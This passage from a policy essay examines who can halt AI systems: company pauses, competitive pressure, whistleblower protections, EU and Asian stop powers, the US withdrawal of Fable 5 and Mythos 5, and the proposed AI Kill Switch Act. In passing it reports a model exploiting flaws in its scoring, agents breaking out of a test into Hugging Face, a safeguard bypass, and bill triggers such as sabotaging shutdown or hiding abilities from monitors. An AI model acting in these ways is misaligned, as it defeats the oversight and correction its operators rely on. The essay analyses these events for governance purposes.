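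The company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls, and moved the model to isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. Development continued, and work that met the new controls could presumably go ahead, so the pause was much narrower than the halt described in the framework.

There is a good case for this response, because OpenAI acted on evidence that was still uncertain and the restrictions were less disruptive than stopping all development would have been. But the company set the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the response without needing anyone outside it to agree that a partial pause was enough.

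In August, Anthropic disclosed two stops of its own. In February it had rolled back a model, Mythos Preview, to an earlier point in training after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring instead of doing the tasks properly. In April it froze production reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. It announced neither delay at the time, so outsiders could not question the evidence or the conditions for resuming while their questions could still have affected the decisions.

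These cases show that leading developers can interrupt valuable work. They are weaker evidence of who has authority inside a company, because they do not show what happens when an engineer wants to stop and an executive wants to continue. A company's record of the stops junior staff requested, including those management refused, would be better evidence.

The companies' written policies also focus on development and release. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not provide for halting a model that customers are already using. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard comes closer, because it requires that the people responsible for oversight be able to understand when and how to interrupt a system. It also asks developers to describe how long it takes to roll back a system or turn off a feature, but it does not require them to build a way to interrupt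 it. A company can still improvise, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but the harm would continue while its staff worked out who decides.

### Commercial pressure

A developer that stops may lose ground to one that does not. Anthropic accounts for this in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, which describes three scenarios that differ in what competitors are doing. The company commits to delay development and deployment as needed in two of them.

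Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, use a simple model to show how competition weakens restraint. They are concerned with the military use of AI research, but the logic also applies to pauses. Each organisation chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1, and its competitors' average restraint is s. With the paper's default numbers, the organisation's payoff is

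Payoff = 0.8 × (1 − r) × s + 0.3 × r − 0.6 × r²

The first term is the advantage from holding back less while others show restraint. The second is the benefit to the organisation's reputation, and the third is the cost of restraint. The payoff is highest when

r = (0.3 − 0.8 × s) / 1.2

If everyone makes the same choice, r equals s and both settle at 0.15. But if the organisations could bind one another to a common level, they would do best at about 0.39, where each one's payoff is roughly 60% higher. In this model, competitors restrain themselves less than they would all prefer, because each would lose by increasing its restraint alone.

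The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. The model assumes that a veto enforces whatever level of restraint people choose, so it cannot show that a veto would solve the problem. Still, it helps explain why a company might call for coordinated limits while continuing to compete. When Anthropic disclosed its two delays, it also urged the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace.

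### Protecting the person who calls a stop

Employees face a similar problem on a smaller scale. An engineer who halts an expensive training run takes the blame if nothing was wrong, but mostly other people benefit if the halt was justified.

California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report certain dangers. According to Perez, the danger must be specific and substantial, threaten public health or safety, and arise from a catastrophic risk. Employees may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, keep anyone who uses it informed, and report to their officers and directors every quarter.

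These laws protect people who report a danger, but they may not cover an engineer who halts a run on her own judgement. They would not protect the wholesaler's clerk, because her employer does not develop models and double payments are not a catastrophe. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld US workers' limited right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. That right allows an employee to step away from a dangerous machine, but not to switch it off for everyone.

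Firms therefore need their own rule that nobody will suffer for a stop made in good faith. The rule must cover mistaken stops. The payment company's staff, for example, should halt a run whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. When the chance is just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 halts will prove unnecessary, even though the decision to halt was correct each time. If managers judge staff by the outcome, they will punish almost everyone who follows the policy, and the rest will learn to wait. Managers should instead ask whether the evidence available at the time justified the decision.

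### A veto for researchers

Sahoo and colleagues propose an institutional veto that would give researchers and affected communities a formal power to refuse the transfer and deployment of research. People would still be free to investigate and publish. The veto would take effect only when a case met a predefined threshold, such as credible evidence of military integration or a violation of international law. A committee would decide each case, with a right of appeal and protection against retaliation for its members.

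They argue that the veto does not need a new treaty. Universities could write it into their contracts, and funders could make it a condition of their grants. Committees dealing with surveillance systems would include civil rights advocates and people from the communities under surveillance, with the same voting power as technical experts. The reasoning is partly practical, since people who live with a system may notice harms that its builders miss.

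An AI company could adapt this design to decide whether to release a new model or restart a suspended training run, since those decisions leave time to collect evidence and hear an appeal. It would be too slow to stop an agent that is already making harmful payments. The company would also need to rewrite the threshold, because a committee could not use "credible military integration" to decide what to do about a model that has learned to cheat its tests.

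The committee's independence would be hard to secure. If the chief executive can replace its members or cut its budget, they may hesitate to block a profitable release. If nobody can replace them, a small group with its own agenda could block harmless work for years. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a veto committee, and recommend studying how real veto decisions turn out. Fixed terms and published reasons for decisions would reduce both risks. A company could also require the committee to renew each refusal after, say, 60 days, but the refusal would have to stay in force until the committee voted. Otherwise management could restart the work by preventing the committee from meeting.

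## Public powers to halt AI systems

A company can abolish its own veto committee, but it cannot abolish a law. Governments can make firms stop AI systems in three ways:

- **A duty to build in the ability to halt.** The developer must supply a system that people can stop.
- **A duty to stop.** The firm running the system must stop it when circumstances set out in the law arise.
- **A power to order a halt.** A public body decides that the system must stop, and the firm has to comply.

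An official's order to halt an AI system achieves little if the firm never built the means to obey it. Even when a stop button exists, it is unlikely to be used if everyone entitled to press it wants the system to keep running.

Perez looked for these powers and duties in forty laws, standards, treaties and company policies on AI, and found a binding requirement of any of the three kinds in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The others mostly restrict a service or its use. For example, California's law may require a developer to revoke a customer's licence.

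Perez's count makes laws with stop requirements look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty documents are state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are standards, principles, pledges and company policies that are not legally binding. Leaving out those, a treaty and an executive order, thirteen general AI laws and regulations remain, and seven of them contain a stop requirement. More worryingly, Perez finds that none of the seven fully explains how the parties should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve, or when they may restart.

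### The European Union

The AI Act's main stopping rules cover high-risk systems, which are either built into regulated products or used for listed purposes, such as judging creditworthiness or ranking emergency calls. Paying suppliers is not a listed purpose, so the wholesaler's agents would probably fall outside these rules.

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The supplier must provide this ability and explain it in the instructions. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use when it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

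Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can require a firm to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and can ban or recall it themselves if the firm does not act. Article 93 lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a large model on which other firms build their products. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

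The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products.

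Suppose that in January 2028 an ambulance service uses an AI agent to rank emergency calls, and an update causes it to rank some heart attacks as minor.

| Who | What they may or must do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher overseeing the agent | Press the stop button | Stop the agent at other ambulance services |
| Ambulance service (deployer) | Suspend use, and inform the supplier and the national authority | Withdraw the system from other customers |
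| Company that supplies the agent | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it | Withdraw the underlying model, if another firm made it |
| National authority | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall | Press the stop button |
| European Commission | Require the model's developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Halt the ambulance service's agent directly |

If the service receives 1,200 calls a day and the agent misjudges one in a hundred, it makes 12 dangerous errors a day. A dispatcher who stops it within an hour will probably prevent all but one of that day's errors. A national authority can set a shorter deadline, but it may give the firm up to fifteen working days to act. In those three weeks, the agent would misjudge about 250 calls.

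The Act therefore relies on the ambulance service for a fast halt, which is reasonable as long as the service notices the problem and can manage without the agent. The button must also put the system in a safe state, which here means sending every call straight to a human dispatcher. If it only switched the agent off, callers could end up in a queue that nobody reads. The Act does not define "safe state", so the supplier and the ambulance service have to work out the details beforehand.

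Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise to withhold or withdraw a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks to be unacceptable. Those risks include people losing the ability to shut the model down.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

The Asian laws on Perez's list include more direct powers, though each has important limits.

| Law | Trigger | Who must act | Main limits |
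|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | An agency requests an emergency shutdown to prevent urgent danger to life or health | The firm that receives the request | The firm may refuse with good cause |
| Korea, AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026 | A breach of the Act's safety duties | The firm operating the system | The order is to end the breach, which may not require a halt |
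| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident | The developer or supplier, which must fix, suspend or withdraw the system | It applies only after something has gone wrong |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content, or a serious or uncorrected violation | The service provider, which must stop the content or, if ordered, the service | It ends a public service, not every use of the model |

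China's 2026 rules on human-like AI companions also provide for suspending a service.

Korea's emergency shutdown is the closest of these to a public stop button. But the minister responsible can only recommend that firms build in a shutdown function, so a firm without one might receive a lawful request and have no quick way to carry it out. The exception for good cause could also lead to disputes during an emergency. A hospital might reasonably refuse to stop a system that its patients depend on, but a firm with a deadline could also claim good cause.

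### American laws before June 2026

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to have this ability before training began. A full shutdown meant ending the training and stopping every copy of the model under the developer's control, including modified versions. Copies that other people had downloaded were exempt because the developer could not reach them. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

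Later state laws focus on reporting. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. These reports can help officials learn from incidents, but neither law lets officials halt a system after receiving a report. The July intrusion at Hugging Face ended long before a 15-day deadline would have passed.

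Federal law has a similar gap. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Perez notes that the order does not specify who may order a halt. When the government wanted to stop two models that month, it used an export law.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

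Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms. Earlier that year, the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms that it feared would allow its models to be used in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had ended this access without needing a threat.

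The crisis developed in about a day. The times below come mainly from Anthropic and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
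| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government allows selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was. US export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the directive covered many of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it removed access for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

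Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

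Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. But he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also objected to the process because the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had tested the safeguards with the government for weeks beforehand.

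Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic, although the company produced much of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. It also discloses that in one case Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement did not mention. It adds that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic shared Amazon's findings with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

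The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare the two cases properly. It may have had evidence of foreign misuse that it could not reveal. Based on what is public, though, the withdrawal looks like a false stop, or at least one much wider than the danger required.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies, and an export expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models over the internet and existing export rules do not control remote access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court had to decide whether the order was lawful.

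### The repair and the staged return

Anthropic says the new classifier it trained blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company accepted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at a Commerce Department testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

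The government brought the models back in stages. On June 26 it let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick could bring the controls back if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

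Starting with a small group of trusted users was sensible, as it was in the wholesaler's staged restart. But nobody had published the conditions for a return in advance, so Anthropic had to negotiate them while its customers waited.

Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. The directive distinguished users by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, an American criminal could in principle have kept using the bypass. The classifier blocked the bypass for everyone. But officials had few better options, because no law gave them a power designed for the purpose.

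### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require AI systems to be built so that they can be halted and would give the government the power to order a halt. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

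It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. A firm must operate such a system, offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The wholesaler would not be covered, but the developer of its model might be. A covered firm would have to be able to:

- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
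- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving dependent services to a backup.

The secretary of homeland security could order a firm to act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, and would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of event would count:

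1. Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
3. It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The firm would carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where possible, and confirm to the department that it had complied. Officials could then inspect the firm's records or premises. The government would not get its own switch, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. A firm that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about fifteen times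 the daily revenue of a firm earning $500 million a year, but it would deter the largest developers much less.

The firm could challenge the order, but it would have to obey in the meantime:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Ask the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Wait for the secretary's decision | Five days after the request, with silence counting as a refusal |
| Ask a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

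The requirement to preserve evidence fills one of the gaps Perez found in other laws. However, the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting. The official who issued the order would also be the first to reconsider it.

### Would the bill have covered the summer's emergencies?

The bill might not have covered either of the events that prompted calls for a kill switch. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Officials could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left their test environment, but they should not have to win that argument to use a law meant for emergencies.

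The Fable 5 bypass would not have qualified either. A user getting past a safeguard is not one of the four incidents unless the system then does something unintended that causes deaths or damage on the required scale. Fable 5 also had no revenue in 2025 because it did not yet exist. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, every new model would be exempt in the year of its release, when people know least about it. The department could correct this because the bill lets it revise the definitions.

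Firms would have 15 days to report a covered incident, so the secretary would need another way to learn about a fast-moving one. The secretary also could not act until an incident occurred, even with good evidence that one was about to. Congress could improve the bill considerably by allowing short orders when danger is imminent and by covering tests whose effects reach other people's systems.

As of November 26, the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE. As introduced, it would bar states from adding new incident-reporting duties, though one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state rules.

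### Emergency orders with an expiry date

Perez proposes a public power to issue time-limited emergency orders to infrastructure firms. Such an order could reach a system whose operator is unknown or refuses to act. During the July attack, an official with this power would have needed to identify only the company whose servers OpenAI's agents were using, not the agents themselves.

The time limit can make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Suppose halting a popular model costs its customers $10 million a day, and the suspected danger would cost $1 billion if it were real. Under the payment company's threshold rule, a halt lasting d days is worthwhile if the probability of danger, p, meets this condition:

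p > d × $10 million / $1 billion, or d%

A three-day halt is therefore justified if the chance of danger is at least 3%. A halt of eighteen days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, requires at least an 18% chance. Both figures assume that people use the time to investigate and repair the fault. A report like Amazon's could justify the first three days, but officials would need better evidence to extend the halt.

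A law based on this idea could work as follows:

1. A named official issues a written order that identifies the system, the danger and the evidence for it.
2. The order applies at the narrowest place that will work, such as one customer's account instead of a whole data centre.
3. The firm complies immediately and preserves the records.
4. The order expires after 72 hours unless an independent judge extends it on stronger evidence.
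5. Any extension states what the firm must show before it can restart.

Secret evidence would complicate the fourth step, but a judge with security clearance could examine it in private. The 72 hours might also be too short to repair a complex system, in which case the government should be able to show the judge what remains to be done.

If a halt has an expiry date, a system that is still harmful could restart because officials missed the deadline. Having a judge on call would reduce this risk. The law could also allow a single automatic one-day extension when a request is already before the court, so that a delay in hearing it would not end the halt.

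### Political misuse

A government could use a stopping power to punish a company it dislikes. The Fable 5 case shows why people worry about this. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier dispute over military contracts, and nobody has shown that it was retaliation. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix" at Anthropic. A company should not have to change its attitude to get a safety order lifted.

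Secrecy makes the problem worse. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told the same hearing that developers now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for new models, a threat that makes the process hardly voluntary.

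This risk of abuse would remain even without a new stopping power, because the government has already shown that it can adapt an old law. A statute with published triggers and early court review would probably leave less room for abuse. The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection by listing the triggers and requiring a report to Congress, but its loss-of-control trigger is broad. AI systems often pursue goals that their developers did not quite intend, and an unfriendly official could interpret the definition to include these cases.

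### Harm to people who depend on the system

A halt can cut off hospitals, companies and researchers that have done nothing wrong. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Anthropic kept its other models running throughout, so many customers probably had a weaker substitute. A substitute would be less helpful to a hospital that had tested its procedures only with Fable 5.

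The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. They should also have to consider it when they issue an order, since they will know by then which services are using the system. For example, an order could switch off a model's hacking abilities without interrupting a hospital's use of the model. This works only if the developer has built the model's service so that it can disable one without the other.

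A mandatory kill switch could also weaken safety. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might treat the legal minimum as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better. This is possible, but it is a reason to make the minimum demanding and test it regularly. A firm that has to demonstrate a halt every few months will find it harder to treat the requirement as paperwork. Thierer also doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to deal with an intrusion. The Hugging Face case supports this doubt, since OpenAI took more than a week to recognise its own agents.

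### Speed and borders

Under the EU's procedure, authorities may allow a firm fifteen working days to act, which could be too slow in an emergency. The American directive imposed a worldwide restriction about a day after Amazon's warning, but with no outside review. Short emergency orders would be as fast as the American directive and would be reviewed promptly. An authority that already has access to a developer's records could act faster still, because it would not first have to find out what happened.

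National borders complicate the use of public powers to halt AI systems. The US directive removed Fable 5 from users around the world because Anthropic is an American company that controls the model's servers. European governments had no power to restore it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. The episode strengthened calls in Europe for AI systems under European control. Having its own models would make Europe less exposed to foreign orders, but the world would also have more systems that no single government could stop.

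The same order could not reach models outside American control. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could match Fable 5's results in Amazon's report. Withdrawing Fable 5 would therefore have left that ability available elsewhere, even if the danger had been as serious as officials feared. Governments could agree to recognise one another's emergency orders, and the ambulance service's supplier would then have to comply with an order from any participating country. But each government would be giving the others some power over services its citizens depend on, so they would probably begin with very short orders and a narrow list of dangers.
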